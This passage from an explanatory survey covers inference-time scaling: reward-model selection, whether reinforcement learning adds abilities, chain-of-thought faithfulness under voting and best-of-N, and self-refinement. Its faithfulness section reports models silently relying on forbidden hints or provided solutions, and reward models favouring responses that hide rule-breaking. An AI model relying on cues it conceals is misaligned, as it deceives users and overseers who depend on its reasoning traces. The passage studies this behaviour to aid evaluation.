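Brown and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off instead of falling when they used a reward model, ArmoRM, to choose among up to 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B on MATH. They also tried a plain vote and a vote weighted by reward. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. However, Stroebl and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues (2022) on how optimising against an imperfect reward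 model can lower true performance.

ArmoRM was a single outcome-style scorer from 2024, so this result also doesn't show how well current reward models or step-by-step scorers would do. They may have less room to improve on voting with recent reasoning models. For the three that Ma and Zhang tested, the gap between voting and coverage was only about 9 points, though on different questions. Most of the correct answers that lost the vote were also fairly common, since keeping only the five most frequent answers to each question reduced coverage only slightly. A selector for these models therefore has to choose among a few common answers more often than it has to find a rare one.

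Running a program doesn't necessarily solve the selection problem either, because, as Ma and Zhang point out, a program can run successfully without solving the question asked.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The models with the best first answers don't always have the highest coverage. Most reasoning models are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers can be checked. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already reach.

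Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the main case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few samples, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of samples grew. With 128 samples per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva mathematics benchmark than its trained version.

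A two-question example shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one question from 20% to 80% but lowers the chance of solving another from 1% to 0%. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 10.5% to 40%, but coverage with 256 samples falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found, in a check of only two problems, that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, which suggests it could have written them. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised coverage at every k they tested. They conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

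Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that coverage counts base models' lucky guesses as successes. They counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of samples k up to 1,024 on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

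Training on answers could improve reasoning if correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, because rewarding right answers would then also reward correct reasoning on average. This explains how a model comes to reason correctly more often, but it doesn't explain how a model learns a kind of reasoning it never produced before.

Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The base models also caught up on code, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very hard to guess. When the researchers read the base model's traces for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one trace with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, and its verdicts on the same trace sometimes conflicted. They reduced this problem by repeating each check and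 reading some difficult cases themselves. But the judge was a distilled reasoning model, so it may have rated traces written in a similar style more highly.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the loss of coverage. During training, their model attempted each problem eight times. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, coverage on that problem with 256 samples is already almost 100%, so further training on it can add almost no coverage but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, accuracy with one sample rose from 37.3% to 37.7% on two benchmarks, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

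The total combines gains and losses. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model could. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance with a standard training method, with losses at 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved problems at 5.4%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

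They developed this into a full method, which raised coverage with 256 samples from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of three questions out of 30. The gains on their other three benchmarks were between zero and 0.4 points. All of these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and one set of training problems.

Coverage doesn't always fall, even with ordinary training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage with 256 samples rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting coverage supports that claim for most questions, but the increase in coverage doesn't.

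Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a problem it can occasionally solve may look impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can bring new problems within reach, because the chances of success on each step multiply. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of solving the whole problem in 256 attempts. If it improves to 90% per step, without learning any new kind of step, it has a 12% chance of solving the problem in a single attempt.

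The evidence suggests that standard training mostly makes models more likely to give answers they could already reach, often while making rare answers less likely. But it also lets them solve some problems that they couldn't solve before with any realistic number of samples. These studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the largest commercial models.

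The loss of rare answers matters most to people who have a good checker. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra samples help most on questions a model solves only occasionally, and that training can leave the model unable to solve these questions. A developer who will show users one answer should compare models by their accuracy with one sample, but one who has a proof checker and a budget for 256 attempts should compare coverage at 256, which may favour an earlier version of the same model.

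## What sampling does to faithfulness

A system that samples many answers generates a reasoning trace for each but returns only one answer. Each trace may or may not be faithful to its own run, and even a faithful trace may not explain the answer the user receives.

### A voted answer has no trace of its own

In the small triangle example, five samples gave 30, 30, 17, 30 and 32 cm, and 30 won the vote. Suppose one of the traces that reached 30 used Pythagoras's theorem, another used the known 5-12-13 right triangle, and the third used trigonometry. Each could accurately describe its own run, but they can't all describe the same process. The final answer came from five runs followed by a count, and no trace includes the count because the software did it after the model had finished.

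No single trace was necessary for the result either. Deleting any one of the three winning traces still leaves 30 with two votes, and 17 and 32 with one each. A test that deletes one trace at a time and checks whether the answer changes would class all three as irrelevant, although together they decided the vote.

Voting can also magnify an influence that the traces don't mention. Suppose the professor's opinion raises the share of samples answering (B) to the television question from 25% to 60%, and nearly all the others answer (D). A vote over many samples will almost always return (D) without the hint and (B) with it. A user who reads one winning trace will probably see an argument for (B) that mentions neither the professor nor the 40% of samples that disagreed.

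### What an honest account would contain

An honest account of a voted answer would need at least:

- the number of votes for each answer, including the losing ones
- the main lines of reasoning behind the winner, and how many samples followed each
- the step at which the losing traces went a different way
- any influence that all the samples shared, such as a hint in the prompt

Software can compile the first three from the traces. The fourth may not appear in any trace, and finding it usually requires changing the prompt and sampling again.

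Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, built a system that supplies much of this. They took 12 traces per question from four small open models, had a larger model break each trace into steps, and merged steps that meant the same thing. A step that rests on no others gets a weight equal to the share of traces that state it. For any other step,

weight = share of traces stating it × average weight of its best-supported set of premises

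A step that appears in 8 of 12 traces and whose premises average 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.33. The system returns the answer with the highest weight and shows the best-supported argument for each rival answer. In one tax-law question, eight traces reached the wrong answer because they assumed that a woman named Alice was the taxpayer. The merged graph shows that this assumption divided the two sides, which a tally of the 8-to-4 vote would not reveal.

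Their results suggest that a single trace does not represent the others well. Alternative arguments for the same answer shared a median of only 29% of their steps with the best-supported argument. Some of this variety comes from mixing models, but traces from a single model also shared only 37% of their steps on average. In a small study, 18 students identified the key steps equally well from the graphs and from a vote tally with all 12 traces (82% correct), but they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs and 5.1 minutes with the tally and traces.

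With the graphs, the system used 4.1 times as many tokens as a plain vote for about the same accuracy (69.4% against 69.0%). Parulekar and colleagues stress that support for a step means agreement, not correctness, and they didn't test faithfulness. Because the system picks the best-supported premises separately at each step, the argument it displays can combine pieces of several traces and match none of them. The argument is a useful summary of the sampled traces, but the models may have reached their answers in some other way.

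An older approach gives all the traces to another model, which writes a final answer with an explanation. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) proposed this because voting discards useful facts in the intermediate steps of traces whose answers lose. The final answer then has its own trace, which researchers can test like any other. But that trace can only be faithful to the second model's reading of the original traces, and anything they omitted is still missing.

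### Mehta's comparison of 1, 5 and 20 samples

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried to measure directly whether more samples make reasoning more faithful. Four models answered 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7, and a vote decided each answer. Mehta scored faithfulness with a simple form of early answering. The model got the same problem with an instruction to give only the final number, and a trace scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 if the two matched. The score for each condition is the average over traces:

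| Model | Accuracy, 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples | Faithfulness score, 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Claude's faithfulness score more than tripled with five samples, while its accuracy fell. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks, second-guessing accurate first intuitions when it has to produce several explicit lines of reasoning. Mehta concludes that there is a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, and that teams should test voting on their own model before using it.

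### Why Claude's jump is probably an error

The overthinking explanation doesn't fit how voting works. Each sample is a separate run with the same prompt and the same settings. The model can't see the other samples or know how many there will be, so it has no reason to reason differently in a batch of five. If a_i is the answer in trace i and d is the direct answer, the score for N samples is

S_N = (1/N) Σ_i 1(a_i ≠ d)

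and its expected value is P(a ≠ d), whatever N is. More samples should make the score more precise without moving it up or down.

The jump is too large to be due to chance. With 100 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 0.07, so a rise of 0.62 is nearly nine standard errors. The later fall from 0.891 to 0.661 is more than three standard errors. The other models' scores moved by 0.10 or less, roughly what we would expect if the number of samples made no difference.

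A score based on the voted answer instead of each trace could depend on N, but that wouldn't rescue the result. With one sample, Claude was right on 78 problems and matched its direct answer on 73, so the direct answer must have been right on at least 51. The five-sample vote was right on about 74. The two must therefore both have been right on at least 25 problems, which would cap the score at 0.75. (This assumes that the direct answers stayed the same, as they mostly should have at a temperature of zero.)

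The later sections of Mehta's paper offer no other explanation, and several of the reported figures don't fit together:

- An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems. A separate breakdown of which problems Claude gained and lost implies 74%.
- The 95% confidence intervals for the single-sample scores are about ±0.04. For 100 yes-or-no results averaging 0.27, the interval should be about ±0.09.
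- Claude's reported effect size at five samples, a Cohen's d of 2.73, is higher than the paper's formula allows. With single-sample scores of 0 or 1 averaging 0.27, it couldn't exceed about 2.
- Mehta counts 26 model calls per problem. The 1 + 5 + 20 traces use all of them, leaving none for the direct answers.

One possible cause is failed requests. Mehta sent up to 100 requests at a time through an intermediary service and doesn't explain what happened when a direct answer failed to arrive or contained no number. If the software counted an empty reply as a different answer, every failure would have made Claude look more faithful. This is only a guess, and checking it would require the raw replies.

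The accuracy of 78% also looks low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ghosal and colleagues tested got 82% on GSM8K with its normal traces. The software cut off traces at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when it couldn't find an answer in a recognised format. Either could have caused a right answer to be marked wrong, and a misread answer is also more likely to differ from the direct one. Claude's accuracy fell by only about four problems, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.58), so there is little evidence for either side of the supposed trade-off.

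Even a corrected version would share the main weakness of early answering, which measures only whether the model needed its trace. DeepSeek answered 98 problems correctly with a trace, so nearly all of its score came from problems it got wrong without a trace.

Mehta asks whether voting filters out unfaithful traces or favours them, which is a better question than the one the experiment answers. Voting might filter them out if they lead to many different answers, or favour them if they mostly lead to the same one. Testing either idea would mean comparing the traces behind the winning answer with those behind the losing answers to the same question, but Mehta's score averages over all of them.

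### The chance that at least one trace discloses a hint

Zaman and Srivastava used sampling for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a model that fails to mention a hint in one trace would mention it in another. Their measure, faithful@k, is the estimate of coverage from the previous section with disclosures in place of right answers:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

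Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, and c is the number of those that disclosed the hint. The researchers drew 128 samples per question and dropped questions where fewer than 32 samples switched.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at k = 16, averaged over three sets of questions. The other two small models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, stayed below 50%. Llama 3.3 70B passed 80% by k = 32. When the hint was metadata or black squares, more samples usually made little difference, although Qwen 3 32B, the reasoning model, improved steadily with both.

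These figures are easy to misread. If each trace has a 10% chance of disclosing the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

The traces have not become more faithful, so someone who reads one still has a 10% chance of learning about the hint. A system that votes and shows one winning trace will usually discard the one that mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. To the objection that faithful@k only picks out lucky runs, they reply that random disclosure would not produce a steady rise or such different curves for different hints. Both replies are weak, because the chance of at least one disclosure can't fall as k grows, whatever the cause, and different base rates are enough to produce different curves. At k = 16, a disclosure rate of 0.1% per sample gives a faithful@k of 1.6%, while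 a rate of 10% gives 81%. They also attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but drawing more samples doesn't raise the limit for any one trace.

Mistakes by the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could also inflate the results. In a manual check of 100 traces, it wrongly flagged about 11% of those that did not disclose the hint. If such errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 16 non-disclosing traces more than 80% of the time. The flat curves for the metadata and black-squares hints show that it can't have erred this often with every hint, but errors may account for part of the rise with the professor hint. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only one of the same 100 traces, which would lower the chance of at least one error in 16 to about 17%, so it would be worth repeating the measurement with a judge like that.

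Faithful@k is still useful to an auditor who can read every sample. One trace that credits the professor is a good reason to remove the opinion from the prompt and see whether the answers change, even if the other 15 traces never mention it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that one trace is a single draw from a distribution, so researchers should measure the effect of a partial trace by sampling many continuations from it. Using this approach, they found that an unmentioned hint influences a trace subtly and cumulatively, and that the influence persists even if they remove the hint partway through. This may be why looking for a single telltale sentence often fails.

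### When a reward model chooses the answer

Best-of-N sampling returns a trace along with its answer, but the choice of trace is no longer random. A reward model that scores the whole response can give it a higher score because its explanation looks good, and the reward model has no access to the process that produced the response.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* using algebra problems from AQuA. The prompt included a "math book" containing the solution, along with an instruction not to use it. They first had a large model write several responses to each of 200 problems and scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Right answers that admitted using the book got lower scores than right answers that didn't admit it. When they removed the instruction, right answers scored highly either way. The reward model was therefore penalising admissions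 of rule-breaking rather than disclosure in general, and it couldn't penalise a response that broke the rule silently.

They then used it to choose among responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Going from 1 sample to 16 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of chosen responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. On 254 test problems, that is a drop from about seven acknowledgements to four, which is weak evidence that more sampling makes them rarer. The larger problem is that acknowledgements were rare even with one sample. Removing the solution from the prompt lowered accuracy by 18.8 points with one sample and 15.0 with 16, so the model relied on the book far more often than its responses acknowledged.

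Ferreira and colleagues also report that the number of unfaithful examples rose consistently with N. They counted a response as unfaithful if it was right, didn't acknowledge the book, and had a counterpart, generated without the solution in the prompt, that was wrong. But the reward model selected only the response generated with the solution, and the counterpart was a random sample. Better selection would increase the count even if the model's use of the book stayed the same, because it would make the selected response right more often without changing the counterpart's accuracy.

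A second task gives clearer evidence that selection can increase reliance on a forbidden cue. The model had to fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a person's profession. With 16 samples instead of one, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the part of this rate that depended on seeing the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgements rose only about half as much, from 23.3% to 30.3%. The judge that identified acknowledgements agreed with human labels on only 79% of responses in this task, so the exact difference is uncertain.

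The study also offers some support for the idea that voting magnifies hidden influences. Including the solution in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 18.1 points when the model wrote one response and always chose the most probable token, and by 26.4 points when a problem counted as correct only if most of 16 sampled responses were correct. Some of this gap may come from the difference in how the model chose tokens.

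These results come from two artificial tasks and small Llama models, and reward models differ in what they penalise, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. If 10% of samples disclose a forbidden hint, a batch of 16 will usually contain a disclosure, and a reward model that penalises disclosure will usually select one of the other samples. A test suite that checks only the answer neither penalises nor rewards disclosure.

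Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the reward model more information. They sampled an answer to the same question with the cue removed, and if the cue seemed to have changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response admitting its use. With 16 samples, their more effective version closed 41% of the gap between having and not having the cue on the algebra problems, and 71% on the pronoun problems. That version requires knowing which answer the cue favours, and both versions work only if the developer already suspects the cue and can remove it from the prompt.

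## How self-refinement changes accuracy

In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites an answer, whereas sampling produces separate answers and leaves each one unchanged. Rewriting can correct a wrong answer or introduce errors into a right one, so accuracy rises only when the model corrects more answers than it spoils. On reasoning problems, the outcome has depended largely on whether the feedback contains information the model couldn't have worked out alone.

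### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the best-known version. The same model M does every step, with a different prompt (p) for each:

y_0 = M(p_answer, x)

f_t = M(p_feedback, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_revise, x, y_0, f_0, …, y_t, f_t)

Here x is the task, y_t is the answer after t revisions, and f_t is the feedback on that answer. In the earlier triangle example, y_0 is 17 cm, f_0 is the comment that a side is missing, and y_1 is 30 cm. The revision prompt includes all earlier answers and feedback so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

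The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score. The software then returns the latest answer. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds, or about nine model calls.

Their prompts included examples of feedback that named a specific fault and proposed a fix. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, good feedback would be that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 is faster. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and zero with no feedback.

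### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback can come from several sources, and they differ in how much they add to what the model already knows:

- **The model itself.** The model rereads its answer and looks for mistakes. This is intrinsic self-correction.
- **Tools and tests.** A program squares the third side and reports that it doesn't equal 25 + 144, or a test suite returns an error message. Unlike a verifier that only selects among answers, the tool sends its result back to the model.
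- **An oracle.** The software compares each answer with the known correct one and stops the loop when they match. This is possible on a benchmark, but anyone who has the correct answer doesn't need the model.

An oracle can improve accuracy without explaining the model's mistakes, because stopping the refinement loop at each correct answer prevents the model from changing it to a wrong one.

### Repairs and spoiled answers

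Suppose a model starts with accuracy a. In one round, it repairs a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

If self-refinement corrects 20% of wrong answers (r = 0.20) and spoils 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05), a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 57.5%. A model that starts at 80% stays there, because it corrects 4 answers in every 100 and spoils 4. A model that starts at 95% falls to 91.3%.

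A round therefore helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than ab, which means that a is below r / (r + b). If the rates stay the same, repeated rounds bring accuracy towards this value from either direction:

a_t = r/(r + b) + (1 − r − b)^t × (a_0 − r/(r + b))

In the example, the limit is 80%. A model that starts at 50% reaches 63.1% after two rounds and 67.3% after three. In practice, the rates probably change, because the model fixes its most obvious mistakes first and the remaining ones are harder to find.

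The formula also shows why self-correction is harder for accurate models. A model that is right 95% of the time and corrects a fifth of its errors must change fewer than about 1 in 95 of its right answers to wrong ones to improve. With an oracle, b is zero, so accuracy can't fall however bad the revisions are.

### Self-Refine's gains

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These are the results for GPT-4:

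| Task | Measure | First output | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | Preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Writing with up to 30 required concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
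| School mathematics | Right answers | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The average gain across models and tasks was about 20 percentage points, but this average combines very different measures. The two dialogue figures add up to 100% because they come from the same head-to-head comparison. The 49-point gain in dialogue means that judges preferred the refined response about three times as often as the original, not that the model got many more answers right.

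Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the share of required concepts that appeared in the text rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after the first round, 46.7% after the second and 49.7% after the third. Each gain was about half the one before, as the formula predicts when r and b are constant.

Mathematics was the exception, where no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, but only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have missed at least three-quarters of its errors. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gains rose to 5 points or more.

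Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics and found that the failures came mostly from poor feedback. The feedback misidentified the error's location in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

### Reported gains that depended on an oracle

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the better-known gains in reasoning came from the experimental setup. They pointed to Shinn and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), where a model uses written reflections on earlier attempts to improve later ones, and to a similar method by Kim and colleagues. Both used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

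Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with and without the oracle. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | With oracle | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
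| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | not tested | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | not tested | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not tested | 37.5% | 36.5% |

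Accuracy rose in every test with the oracle and fell in every test without it. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell so far that one round of self-refinement must have made about half of its right answers wrong, or more if it also corrected any wrong ones.

Random guessing would nearly match GPT-3.5's oracle result on CommonSenseQA and beat GPT-4's, so these results are less impressive than they look. Each question has five options. If an oracle rejects the first answer and allows two more guesses, random guesses among the remaining four options find the right one half the time. This would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its work. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing but reached 85.5% by reviewing, probably because it tended to keep its original answer.

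In one GSM8K example, GPT-3.5 corrected a mistake when it reviewed its answer. The problem asks how much Christina will spend on gift bags at $2 each. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, getting $18. On review, it identified the double adjustment and corrected the answer to $24. In another example, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day would spend $75 in 30 days if four yogurts cost $5. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it wrongly reported a mistake in the calculation and changed the answer to an incorrect one.

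The wording of that instruction may have contributed, since it implies there is a problem to find. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. None improved accuracy, but the size of the fall varied widely between prompts. After one round, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K was 43.5% with one prompt and 58.0% with another. GPT-4-Turbo's fell by half a percentage point with the best prompt, or one question out of 200. The results are good evidence that these models couldn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it, but weaker evidence that reviewing always does harm.

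### Gains from better prompts and more answers

A longer revision prompt can also contain instructions that the first prompt left out. Huang and colleagues found this problem in the Self-Refine task with up to 30 required concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. With the original prompts, refinement raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1% in their replication. When they told the model at the start to include every concept, its first attempt included 81.8% of them, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%.

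Another problem is comparing refinement with a single answer, which costs much less. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues compared a published version of this method with a vote on GSM8K, using GPT-3.5:

| Method | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
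| Vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Vote | 9 | 88.2% |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer, but less accurate than a vote over the same number of responses. A vote over three responses was nearly as accurate as a debate that used nine.

Madaan and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation for their own gains. They used ChatGPT to write four first drafts and found that people still preferred the refined output to all four. This is reasonable evidence for tasks such as writing, where a draft can be better or worse in many ways, but weak evidence for mathematics, where refinement had barely changed accuracy.

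### Conditions for useful self-correction

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Self-Refine's gains came mainly from tasks where a model can easily detect what is missing, such as a required word. Huang and colleagues accept that models may be better at judging style or safety than at judging their own reasoning. They also recommend using outside feedback when it is available, and cite work in which models repaired programs using the results of running them. Kamoi and colleagues' survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), similarly concludes that the task, reliable outside feedback and training matter.

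There is also an argument that a model can improve its reasoning without outside feedback. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) treats some wrong answers as random slips. Suppose the answer a model is inclined to give is right with probability λ, but the model slips with probability h and gives one of the other k − 1 possible answers. Its accuracy is then

λ(1 − h) + h(1 − λ)/(k − 1)

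With λ = 80%, h = 10% and five possible answers, accuracy is 72.5%. If a second look halved the slips, accuracy would rise to about 76%. Removing more slips could bring it closer to 80% but not above, because that doesn't change an answer the model is confidently wrong about.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to argue that refinement is better than sampling, because every new sample can contain the same slips. But a vote across samples would remove most of them. If the language model gives its intended answer in 90% of samples, that answer wins almost every vote, and accuracy approaches the same 80%. Random slips are therefore a reason to use more compute, but not to use it for revision in particular.

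### Open-ended answers and multiple choice

How often a model changes its answer depends on whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in both forms. Some questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and others invited common misconceptions. The models then reviewed their answers up to five times.

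With open-ended questions, the models changed their answers often. The first one or two rounds corrected many mistakes, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones as the models drifted away from the question. With multiple choice, the models rarely corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. Rahmani and colleagues call this logit inertia. The model can only shift probability among fixed options, and a short review seldom shifts enough to change which option is most likely.

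Starting accuracy also contributes to the difference. On the pronoun questions, even the best models levelled off at around 50% with multiple choice and stayed below 20% without it. The open-ended version left many more wrong answers to correct and fewer right answers to make wrong. Self-refinement could therefore correct more answers there without correcting a larger share of the wrong ones.

A simple case shows how the number of options matters. Suppose a model changes its answer with probability c, whether or not the answer is right, and picks one of the other k − 1 options at random. Every change to a right answer spoils it, so b = c, but only some changes to a wrong answer repair it, so r = c/(k − 1). The limit is

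r/(r + b) = 1/k

which is the accuracy of random guessing. With five options, careless revision therefore pulls accuracy towards 20%. In open-ended mathematics there are countless wrong answers, so careless revision repairs almost nothing, and any lasting improvement has to come from finding real mistakes.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after self-refinement, which is what we would expect if it had changed 54% of its answers at random. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards another option. Rahmani and colleagues, by contrast, found that multiple-choice answers were stable. Their prompt asked models only to review their previous responses, which may explain part of the difference, but they also used different models and questions.

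In both formats, accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. Rahmani and colleagues found that larger models and step-by-step prompts could raise accuracy, but neither kept it improving in later rounds.

### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting leaves r and b at the values set by ordinary training. Developers can instead train a model to revise its answers. SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024) does this with reinforcement learning over several turns, which trains the model on the revision as well as the first attempt.

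A model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it, so this reward isn't enough to teach self-correction. That strategy would raise first-attempt accuracy, a, but leave the rates of repaired and spoiled answers, r and b, at zero. To tell whether the training worked, researchers need to report accuracy before and after revision, along with the numbers of repaired and spoiled answers. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that improves from 60% to 70% by revising from one that starts at 70% and never changes its answers.

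ReVISE (2025) trains the model to check its own answer and decide whether to stop or refine it. If the check is accurate, this mainly lowers b, because the model keeps its correct answers.

Reasoning models may learn something similar from their ordinary training, which can make them more likely to recheck their work within the trace. The first answer a user sees may then already reflect several revisions.

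### Revising or sampling again

Revision uses extra compute, so it should be compared with a vote that uses the same amount. In an early comparison, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the best mix of revisions and parallel samples depended on the difficulty of the question.

Bilal and colleagues combined the two methods. Their system wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem and put every one through four rounds of revision. In each round, the model continued or rewrote its reasoning, criticised the result and corrected it. The system then took a vote. This needs 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for an ordinary vote. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks:

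| Model | Vote over 8 | Reward model picks from 8 | Refinement, then vote | Compute compared with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | about 6 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% | about 34 times |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% | about 21 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | about 23 times |

The last column is an estimate based on the reported differences in compute and the assumption that eight samples use eight times as much compute as one answer. By this estimate, a vote with the same compute would have used roughly 50 to 270 samples.

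Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the number of initial samples equal, but not the compute. Refinement might still be more accurate than voting at equal compute, because voting's accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows. They support this with evidence that extra samples are repetitive. On AIME 2024 problems, two samples formed an average of about 1.2 groups of similar traces, and 32 samples formed only about 2.5. But they grouped traces by how similar their text was, and two traces about the same problem can have similar wording and still reach different answers.

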